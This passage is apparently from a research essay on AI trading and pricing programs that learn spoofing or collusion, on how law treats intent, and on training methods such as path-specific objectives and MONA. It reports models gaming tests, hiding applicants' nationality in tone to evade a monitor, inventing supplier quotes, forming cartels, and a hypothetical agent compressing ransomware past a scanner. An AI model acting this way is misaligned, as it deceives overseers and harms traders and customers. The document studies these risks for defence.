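| Byrd's learned spoofer | Not the program; perhaps its owner, if the owner knows | Probably by Ward and colleagues' test, doubtful by Ashton's | Yes, if the profit came from misled traders |
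| A trader that overpays to move a benchmark | Depends on the person behind it | It intends to move the number, but not to mislead anyone | Doubtful, since nobody misjudges anything |
| Two Q-learning sellers with high prices | No | Unclear | Mostly no |
| A language model that names the law and then fixes prices | Possibly | Testable, but not yet tested | Depends on whom it influences and how |

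The random order doesn't count as manipulation on any of the three positions, even if it misleads someone. But if the order happens to earn a profit because other traders follow it, the learner's estimate of that action's value rises. When the learner repeats the order because of that higher estimate, the order's influence on other traders is part of the reason it was placed. Manipulation can therefore begin by accident in such a learner, and the change need not happen at a single moment.

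The benchmark trader shows that functional intent alone doesn't amount to manipulating a person. The trader overpays in order to move the benchmark, since it would stop overpaying if the benchmark were going to rise by the same amount anyway, but it doesn't give anyone a false belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case by Joel Rudinow in which a man who wants a hospital bed pretends to be suicidal. He fools a police officer, who takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. Spoofed traders are fooled like the officer, while whoever pays out on the benchmark contracts is obliged to act, like the psychiatrist. Some philosophers say that the officer and the psychiatrist have both been manipulated. Claudia Mills prefers to keep the word for cases like the officer's, where the manipulator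 changes how someone sees the choice and not the choice itself.

The Q-learning sellers have already faced something like a test with a guaranteed effect. If a seller keeps its price high so that its rival will too, it should undercut a rival that charges the monopoly price no matter what. The sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained charged low prices against such a rival, but they charged almost as little against every other scripted rival, so we can't attribute the low prices to the guarantee. The sellers' influence on each other explains, at most, part of the original high prices.

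Even when the language model writes that price-fixing may be illegal and then proposes it, its knowledge of the law doesn't show what it was trying to achieve. To test that, a researcher could tell the model that its rivals will charge $2.15 whatever happens, and see whether it still proposes a price floor of $2.15. If it does, raising their prices probably wasn't its reason for the proposal.

Whether an act counts as manipulation also depends on whom it affects. The trickery account covers the invented quotes that some models sent to suppliers, but not an openly proposed cartel, which deceives none of its members. The cartel's customers pay more, but nobody has changed what they believe or worn down their will. On most accounts, a cartel can therefore harm people without manipulating anyone.

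### Advertisements and large trades

One objection to dropping the intent requirement is that nearly everything in a market would count as manipulation. Advertisers want to change what people do, and any large purchase changes what other traders think a share is worth.

The explanatory condition of Pepp and colleagues distinguishes ordinary large trades from spoofing quite well. When a pension fund buys a million shares, other traders may conclude that the fund knows something, but this only raises the price the fund pays and doesn't explain why it bought. A spoofer's bid can be just as large, but the spoofer posts it because other traders will draw that conclusion.

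Advertisements are a harder case, since they exist because they influence people. Whether they are manipulative depends on what kind of influence counts. Pepp and colleagues suggest combining their condition with an account like Anne Barnhill's, on which manipulation makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal, typically against their own interest. On the combined account, an accurate advertisement for a cheaper brand of soap wouldn't be manipulative, but a slogan that leads people to spend more than they can afford might be.

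The soap advertisement is a harder case for Klenk's view. The company prints the price because that sells soap, and it would have printed something else if that had sold more. It is indifferent to whether its method reveals reasons, so on Klenk's view the accurate advertisement is manipulative too. An honest sell order on an exchange would also count as manipulative, because the seller offers a good price to attract a buyer and doesn't care whether the buyer understands why it is good.

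Klenk replies that manipulation, as he defines it, isn't wrong by definition, and he suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents steer small children. He also concedes that the risk of counting too many AI systems as manipulative is still an open challenge. His reply is consistent, but it makes the concept less useful for regulating markets. If honest offers and spoofed bids are both manipulation, we need another criterion for deciding which to forbid.

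Carroll and colleagues similarly warn against treating all intentional influence as manipulative. A program that chooses the order of math exercises is supposed to change what students believe about math. The example also shows that adding intent to the definition wouldn't exclude honest advertising, since advertisers intend their influence, as teachers do. The spoofed bid differs from the honest advertisement because it works by giving people a false picture, and we can check that without settling what the trader meant.

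### Intent to cancel

Since 2010, the US Commodity Exchange Act has banned spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the order before anyone fills it. In 2013 guidance, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the act, said that a spoofer must act with some degree of intent beyond recklessness.

A trader can intend to mislead without intending to cancel. The market maker in the two-step example posts its large bid to tilt the book, so it has functional intent to mislead other traders, but it would prefer the bid to fill and has no wish to cancel it. If a human trader reasoned the same way, a prosecutor might struggle to prove spoofing.

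*United States v. Coscia* (2017) shows how prosecutors can prove intent when a program places the orders. A federal appeals court upheld Michael Coscia's conviction, the first criminal conviction under the spoofing ban. The programmer Coscia had hired testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as a decoy. Trading records supported this testimony, showing that on one exchange about 36% of Coscia's small orders filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones. Coscia objected that legitimate traders also place orders they expect to cancel. The court answered that those traders cancel when some later condition is met, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to fill.

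With a learned spoofer, the prosecutor would have the trading records but no such conversation with a programmer. The records might show that the program's large orders almost never filled and that it cancelled them soon after trading on the other side, but not that any person intended this. A firm that studied the records and kept the program running would be easier to convict than one that never looked, which gives firms a reason not to look.

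A separate CFTC rule partly fills this gap because it covers reckless manipulative schemes. A firm that ignored obvious warnings might break that rule. But a careful firm whose program learned to spoof anyway would probably break neither rule, even though the traders it misled would have lost just as much.

### Laws that look at effects

Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation defines market manipulation mainly by its effects. A person can commit it by placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or by pushing the price to an abnormal or artificial level. The article also mentions algorithmic trading and the manipulation of benchmarks. Britain kept this approach after leaving the EU, and Carroll and colleagues contrast it with the American requirement of intent.

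Article 12 could therefore cover Byrd's learned spoofer and the benchmark trader without any inquiry into what a program or its owner intended. It might even cover an order that a learner placed at random, if the order was large enough to mislead people. None of the three philosophical positions goes that far. The regulation does offer a defense based partly on purpose, but instead of anyone having to prove a bad purpose, the trader has to show that they traded for legitimate reasons and in line with a practice the regulator has accepted.

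This makes sense if the main aim is to stop the behavior and compensate for the damage, but prison is different. A separate EU directive requires countries to criminalize market manipulation only when it is serious and intentional. Carroll and colleagues also cite a warning that removing intent from criminal law isn't straightforward. A regulator can reasonably order a firm to switch off a spoofing program, or take back its profits, before anyone decides whether a person deserves punishment.

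The EU's AI Act mixes the two approaches. Parliament's draft of June 2023, which Franklin and colleagues analyze, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with either the objective or the effect of seriously distorting people's behavior. The final act kept both parts, so an effect on behavior is enough, but the technique must still be purposeful. Franklin and colleagues propose judging this by incentives, covertness and Ashton's four conditions. If we apply those conditions strictly, a learner that can't observe or foresee its effect on people would escape the ban, however much harm it did.

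### High prices without an agreement

In American antitrust law, the main question is whether sellers agreed, because the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Sellers who merely watch each other and keep their prices high don't break it. Unlike two Q-learning sellers that never communicate, language models that propose a price floor by email and receive acceptances have produced something that looks very much like an agreement, although a court would still have to attribute it to their owners.

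Some states have extended their laws to cover pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing someone into adopting the prices it recommends. A New York law signed in October 2025 covers software that combines data from several landlords and recommends rents, and a landlord can violate it by following those recommendations knowingly or with reckless disregard.

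Both laws address firms that coordinate through a shared tool. Neither would cover two shops that each train their own pricing program and never agree on anything, which is the situation in most of the pricing experiments. Testing for intent also helps least in this situation, because many of those sellers kept their prices high by mistake, and even a perfect test would find nothing to forbid.

### Rules about conduct

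One response is to write rules about what programs do and leave intent out. Pepp and colleagues give a practical reason for this. People's intentions are hard to judge accurately, and most of us wouldn't want a regulator to police every manipulative remark. We object less to regulating software, and it is usually easier to establish what influence a system has, and what sustains that influence, than what somebody was thinking.

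A rule could forbid a specific pattern of conduct, such as repeatedly posting large orders on one side of the book, trading on the other side, and then cancelling. But a program that optimizes for profit may find a harmful pattern that the rule narrowly misses, as Byrd's guided learners may have done when they kept their detector scores low while other traders still lost heavily.

A rule could also define manipulation by its effects, as Article 12 does. Such a rule would be harder to evade but also harder to apply, since honest orders can mislead people too. If market makers were liable for every order that somebody misread, they might quote worse prices or stop quoting, which would hurt ordinary investors.

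The functional test could serve as evidence, though not as a definition of the offense. A human trader's decisions can't be rerun with one condition changed, but a program's can. A regulator can ask a firm to run its program in a simulated market, first with traders that react to its orders and then with traders that don't, and to retrain it under both conditions. If the large bids appear only when others react to them, the firm needs a good explanation. The result would be only as good as the simulation, and a language model might behave differently if there were signs that it was being tested. Still, the test would give courts firmer evidence than a guess about the program's intent.

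Even a rule of this kind would not cover some possible harms. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that trading models might learn that market stress increases their profits, and then act to make it more likely. The committee did not report having observed this. If a program learned to deepen a crash by selling shares it owned, it would have functional intent to cause stress. But its orders would be genuine and it might not mislead anyone, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the resulting prices were artificial.

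## Whether limiting a service to its task keeps it safe

Whoever writes rules for a program's conduct has to anticipate what it might do. Drexler hoped to avoid some of that work by giving AI systems tasks that leave them no reason to affect the wider world.

Part of his argument is that a company's development team trains a system, tests it, releases a fixed version and later replaces it with a better one. The translation system a customer uses doesn't need to be able to improve itself, so the team can test the same software the customer will run.

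Drexler also argues that a system with a limited task has no use for wider goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many different goals would lead a capable agent to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost anything. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system that has to translate one sentence quickly and cheaply would only waste time by acquiring more computers. On this view, stronger optimization can make a system safer by removing activity outside the task, which uses up time and computing power. Drexler compares this to a racing car, which can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers left out whatever didn't make it faster.

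This argument requires limits on a program's time and resources as well as a narrow subject. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a program trying to play the best possible game of chess could benefit from turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that people would keep services this limited. He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a single agent. As an example, he couldn't see how to divide the writing of his own essay between separate services, because he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he went.

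Ngo also expected companies to remove people who slow things down. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice has little left to do, and the system might end up with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

Other commentators suggested fast stock trading as a case where waiting for human approval might cost too much. They also noted that a narrow goal is harder to recognize once a system has a memory. A translation program that starts afresh with each sentence clearly isn't planning ahead, but a pricing program that remembers the last round could be.

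### Whether profit-seeking is a bounded task

The best defense of Drexler's proposal is that the market experiments don't test it, because a program told to make as much money as possible never finishes its task. Drexler warns about letting such a program act freely on the internet. It could bet that a price will fall, then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. He also warns of "enormous risks" from autonomous companies that maximize profit without constraint.

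The defense is right that none of the objectives in the main experiments specified how much profit was enough. But a task can also be bounded in subject matter, time, resources, permitted actions or effects on the world, and most of the experiments had several of these limits. Tsaknaki and colleagues' learner had a deadline, Byrd's trader had a short list of actions, and Calvano and colleagues' sellers could only set a price.

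Most of the programs had no limit on their effects and lost no reward for what they did to others. The exception was Byrd's guided learners, which a detector steered away from spoofing. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that one subject, a deadline and a short list of actions are enough. But they don't show that a service would fail if its designers also limited its effects, as Drexler asks.

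A defender could also replace the goal of maximum profit with a profit target. Byrd's fixed honest policy earned $517 a day on average, so a trader that gets no credit for anything above $500 could often succeed honestly. But it could reach the target by spoofing too, perhaps on more days. The target would remove most of the extra reward for spoofing without giving the trader any reason to prefer honesty.

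### Shortening the time horizon

A spoofer profits from its bid only after other traders react, so a designer could try to prevent spoofing by setting the discount factor to zero. But this could also make the trader useless. Byrd's trader pays fees before it earns any profit, so with a discount factor of zero it would learn never to buy.

Short-sighted training can also fail to produce short-sighted behavior. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies programs that change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by learning its readers' tastes or by making those tastes easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a behavior would raise the program's score but the program learns as if it wouldn't. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the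 reward stays the same.

In one of their tests, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In any round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating, but it lowers the next round's score by a whole point. A program that always defects earns −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers expected the programs to defect because they learned with a discount factor of zero. With the basic training method, they almost always did.

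The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Copies that happen to cooperate most of the time score about 0, while defectors score about −0.5, so the outer loop keeps the cooperators, even though each copy still learns only from its current reward. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating.

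A trading firm could create the same effect without using this method. Suppose it runs 50 short-sighted programs and each month keeps the ones that made the most money. A program that happened to profit by misleading other traders would survive, whatever its discount factor. Drexler says the development process makes services testable, but that process also selects among them. He describes learning algorithms as competing for their developers' approval, so the survival of misleading programs depends largely on whether the developers look at anything besides profit.

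Q-learning with a discount factor of zero failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues explain that the program usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher. This makes cooperation look better for the current round than it is. The short-sighted sellers whose prices stayed high had similarly misleading estimates.

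The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for another learner, so it gains no advantage over that learner. Context swapping worked well in the simple tests, although in one setup the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in a simulated news service, where the outer loop had made recommendations more accurate but had also changed readers' interests faster and further. A trading firm would struggle to use context swapping in a real market, because it has no copies of the market to move its programs between.

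A short time horizon also doesn't prevent effects that raise the reward immediately, such as when a purchase pushes up the measured value of the shares the program holds.

### Taking actions away

Removing an action works best when the program can do its job without that action. Byrd's restricted learner, for example, could still trade without the waiting bids it would have needed to spoof.

A seller, by contrast, has to set a price, so the designer can only restrict which prices it may choose. In the earlier market with a competitive price of 4 and a monopoly price of 6, a cap of 5 would still let two sellers earn 35 each, compared with 32 at the competitive price. A cap of 4 would prevent this, but whoever set it would have to know the competitive price and update the cap whenever costs or demand changed.

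A limit on resources can also fail to prevent the harmful behavior. In the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, the learner could trade up to 15 units per step, but a round trip of equal purchases and a single sale is profitable only if each purchase is below about 0.14 units. This threshold is the same for any number of purchases, n, because the expected gain and the costs both grow in proportion to n(n + 1). A much lower maximum would therefore have left the profitable plans available, while a minimum order above 0.14 units would have ruled out plans of this shape. A designer worried about manipulation would probably have thought first of limiting large orders.

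Language models are even harder to restrict by limiting which actions they can take. A model that can email its suppliers can lie to them, and taking away its email would also stop it from negotiating.

### Giving no credit for influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) changes what counts toward a system's objective without restricting its actions. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how we want that part to be and if deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. One example is a person's political beliefs. Another is the market price of an asset, which it may be illegal to influence deliberately.

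Their method calculates the reward as if the program couldn't affect the delicate part:

1. The designer decides which parts of the world are delicate.
2. The designer chooses a default way for the program to behave, such as a policy that people already trust.
3. A simulation or forecast estimates what the delicate part would be like under the default. A cruder version assumes that it stays as it is now.
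4. Training calculates the reward for each possible action with the delicate part set to this estimate.
5. The program takes the action with the highest result, observes what actually happened, and chooses again from there.

If Z is the delicate part and Z_d is its value under the default, the method maximizes

E[U with Z set to Z_d]

In effect, this turns the fixed-response test into a training method.

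In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If training treats the person's position as delicate, and so assumes it won't change, the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. The agent can still respond to accidents. When the researchers gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

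In the two-price market with a discount factor of 0.9, the program learns to charge 3 if training treats the rival's price as delicate and holds it at 4. Against the copying rival, the owner then earns a profit of 110 instead of 150, but buyers pay less.

The result is less complete for spoofing. In the two-step example, a market maker that can hold stock cheaply would still bid even if it got no credit for other traders' reactions, and would have no reason to prefer a small bid to a large one. If it happened to choose the large one, the bid would mislead people as much as before.

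The method therefore needs what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method in a version of the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had used, treating readers' preferences as the delicate part. Preferences changed less than with ordinary training, the recommendations were about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still changed, even with random recommendations, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw.

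Using the method in a real market would require an estimate of what other traders would have done if the program had acted differently. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that when effects unfold over several steps, experiments can't establish this without further assumptions. A simulator can provide an estimate, but its accuracy depends on how well the simulator models other traders.

Treating the whole market price as delicate could make some programs more disruptive. A fund buying a million shares normally spreads out its purchases because buying pushes up the price. If training ignored that effect, the fund's program would lose one of its reasons to buy slowly. The method also wouldn't help with sellers that overcharge because they misjudge their customers, since those sellers aren't trying to influence anyone.

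### Approval in place of later reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, return to short-sighted training and try to recover some of the foresight it loses. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the program receives

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the ordinary reward for that step and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Training raises this sum for the current step and ignores the rewards of later steps. The overseer can be a person or another AI system, but must judge the action without seeing how it turns out.

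An overseer of Byrd's trader could approve of buying cheaply, and the trader would learn to do so even though the profit comes later. If the overseer could recognize bids meant to mislead and disapproved of them, the trader would have no incentive to learn to post them.

Using Everitt and colleagues' definition of a control incentive, the researchers prove that an ordinary learner has an incentive to control the current state and all later states and rewards. A MONA learner has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval, so it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

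In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. Given the same rewards at each step, a model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

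In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new text whether to approve the loan. The researchers had made up the applications so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized the model for mentioning nationality.

The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, whose loan was supposed to be approved. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without that information, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

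The difference between the two scores is the accuracy lost by using MONA here, and the loss was worth accepting because the extra accuracy came from breaking a rule. Sometimes the lost performance would be valuable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that a program trained this way would find a move as surprising as AlphaGo's Move 37. They say current systems probably don't need MONA, and present it as preparation for more capable ones. A trading firm that used it could lose most of its profit, since Byrd's unconstrained learner earned far more than the fixed honest policy.

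The overseer also has to judge plans without relying on their results. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made, the model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality. A trading firm could make the same mistake by approving the kinds of orders that had been profitable the month before.

MONA doesn't prevent harmful actions that earn a high reward in a single step. In MONA, a step ends when the program receives a reward or a response that it could act on. An invented quote emailed to a supplier might therefore earn a reward only in a later step, when the supplier offers a discount, and training would encourage the quote only if the overseer approved of it. An overseer who compared the email with the purchase records would reject the quote, but one who read only the email might think it was good negotiating. An overseer of a pricing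 program who valued avoiding price wars could bring back high prices by approving them.

### Detectors used in training

A detector used in training discourages only the behavior it recognizes, as Byrd acknowledged about the guided learners. The monitor in the loan experiment had the same weakness.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe how this could happen with an agent trained to make money using a computer. The agent might discover that it can send people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. A scanner that checks outgoing code might catch this. But if training penalizes the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The owner would then lose a useful warning, and the attacks would continue.

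An owner could keep one detector out of training and use it only to check the finished program. But if the owner kept retraining the program until it passed, the repeated checks would select for programs that the detector misses.

### Services outside markets

The market results are most likely to carry over to another service when all of these conditions hold:

- Other people's or programs' responses affect the system's reward.
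- The system's actions reach those people or programs in time to change their responses.
- The system can learn about this connection during training or already knows about it.

A system that meets all three might still behave well, because influencing people may not be worthwhile, or training may not find a way to do it. Some influence is also part of the job. How well a service meets these conditions depends on how its designers score it as well as on its subject:

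| Service and score | Do responses affect the score? | Do its actions reach people in time? | Can it learn the connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design, scored by laboratory measurements | No | Not in a way that affects the score | There is none to learn |
| Translation, scored against existing translations | No | Not in a way that affects the score | There is none to learn |
| Translation, scored by customers' ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the ratings |
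| Tutoring, scored by later exam results | Yes | Yes | Yes, if training includes the results |
| Recommendation, trained only on old clicks | Not during training | Only once in use | Possibly, from patterns in the records |
| Recommendation, trained on live clicks | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially if later clicks count |
| Negotiation, scored by the agreed price | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a language model may already know it |

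A protein-design system scored on whether its proteins bind to their target can't raise its score through persuasion. But if the designers rewarded it whenever a scientist chose one of its proteins for testing, it could gain by making weak designs sound promising.

Translation works as an example of a safe service because of how the designers score it, as well as because its subject is narrow. Drexler expects such a system to have broad knowledge, which could include how to persuade people. If the designers score each translation by comparing it with an existing one, using that knowledge to influence readers would not raise the score. If readers rate the translation instead, the system might get better ratings by softening an angry letter.

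A tutor is supposed to change what students know, so a designer shouldn't remove all credit for influencing them. Problems are more likely if the score rewards something other than learning, such as the time students spend with the tutor. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships and making conversations last as long as possible.

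Recommendation systems show why the training method matters. A program trained on old records can't experiment on readers while it learns, because the records don't change in response to its recommendations. But if the company then keeps whichever version gets the most clicks over the following months, that selection can favor versions that change readers' tastes.

Drexler proposes reducing this kind of incentive in systems that give advice by scoring each plan on its value assuming the client follows it. Suppose plan A would be worth 10 to a client who followed it, and half of clients would. Plan B would be worth only 8, but nine in ten clients would follow it if it were presented in a frightening way. If the system is scored on the average result, plan A scores 5 and plan B scores 7.2, so the system learns to frighten people into choosing the worse plan. Under Drexler's scoring, plan A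 scores 10 and plan B scores 8, and frightening people does not raise the score.

This treats the client's decision much as a path-specific objective treats a delicate part of the world. But Drexler warns that competition among developers for customers may still favor the most appealing advice over the most useful.

### Several services together

Services can also influence one another. Drexler, writing about systems that answer questions and check each other's answers, argues that collusion is easiest when a few similar systems meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. Designers can make collusion harder by using many different systems and giving each a separate problem, with no memory of earlier problems.

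The pricing experiments had nearly all the conditions that Drexler associates with collusion. Most of the extra price disappeared when sellers met partners from other training runs, which fits his emphasis on similarity and shared history. But competing shops usually can't hide their prices from one another or make sure they meet only once. Variety isn't always enough to prevent collusion, since language models from different companies formed cartels in Andon Labs' simulated market.

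Combining services can also bring back a goal that none of them has individually. Ngo worries about an overseer that assigns work to other services and carries out complex plans over long periods. He guesses that Drexler would build this overseer out of bounded services too, so their underlying disagreement may be about whether a system built that way could compete.

Suppose a company has a translator, a recommender and an adviser, each with a score that gives no credit for influencing customers. It then adds a manager program that assigns customers to services and is rewarded for the company's total revenue. The manager's reward now depends on how customers respond, and it can influence them through the other services. Each service could pass its own tests while the manager learned to send anxious customers to whichever service got them to spend the most.
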